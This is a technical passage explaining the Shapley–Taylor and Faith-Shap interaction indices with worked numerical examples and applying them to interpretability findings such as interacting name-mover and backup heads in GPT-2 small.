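The simplest alternative is to report the interaction separately instead of dividing it between the features. An interaction index assigns one number to each feature and another to each pair, and can also assign numbers to larger groups. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal proposed in 2020, gives each feature its effect when switched on alone and assigns the rest of the total to pairs. In the example with values of 40 (neither feature on), 50 (A alone), 44 (B alone) and 70 (both), A gets 10, B gets 4 and the pair gets 16.

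With more than two features, single and pair effects can't always reproduce the result of every run, so the researcher has to decide where to accept errors. Faith-Shap, a 2023 method by Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar that *shapiq* (2024) cites, fits these effects to the results of all the combinations of features. The fit must be exact when all the features are off and when all of them are on, and errors on the other combinations are weighted in the same way as in the Shapley value.

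Suppose again that any one of three features is enough to add 20 points. Under Shapley–Taylor, each feature gets 20. A pair's interaction is 20 − 20 − 20 + 0 = −20 when the third feature is off and zero when it is on. With three features, the index weights these values by two thirds and one third, so each pair gets −13.33. The total is 3 × 20 − 3 × 13.33 = 20, which matches the effect of all three features together.

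For Faith-Shap, let each feature get $a$ and each pair get $b$. The prediction with all three features on must be exact, so $3a + 3b = 20$. The prediction is $a$ with one feature on and $2a + b$ with two, and the correct answer is 20 in both cases. The weights happen to be equal here, so the method minimises

$$(a-20)^2 + (2a+b-20)^2.$$

The solution is $a = 16.67$ and $b = -10$.

| Features on | Actual gain | Shapley–Taylor prediction | Faith-Shap prediction |
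|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 20 | 16.67 |
| Two | 20 | 26.67 | 23.33 |
| Three | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Shapley–Taylor gives the exact effect of each feature alone, and all its errors are on pairs. Faith-Shap has smaller errors, spread over both single features and pairs. Shapley–Taylor is therefore better for measuring single features, and Faith-Shap for predicting combinations. Both give negative interactions, which show that the features overlap, whereas the ordinary Shapley values of 6.67 each don't show this.

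Unlike Shapley values, interaction indices have the disadvantage of depending on the state the researcher starts from. If we start with both features on and switch them off, A's effect is 26, B's is 20 and the interaction is −16. The numbers still add up to 30, but the features now seem to overlap instead of reinforcing each other. The Shapley values are 18 and 12 whether the features are switched on or off. Anyone who reports an interaction therefore has to say which way the interventions went.

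Researchers have already applied these ideas inside neural networks. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) lists several methods that treat neurons as the players. More recent work on language models, such as Butler and colleagues' work on attention heads and Ma and colleagues' on SAE features, tends to estimate interactions instead of dividing them. The main effects in Ma and colleagues' additive model are what game theorists call the Banzhaf index, an alternative to the Shapley value in which the shares don't have to add up to the total effect.

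In Gong and colleagues' measurements of GPT-2 small, dividing the effect into shares would hide that most of the damage occurs only when both the name movers and their backups are missing. If we treat each group as one player, the Shapley values are 0.64 for the name movers and 0.66 for the backups, which suggest that each group accounts for about half of the damage. The undivided figures are 0.28 for removing the name movers alone, 0.30 for removing the backups alone, and a further 0.72 when both are missing.
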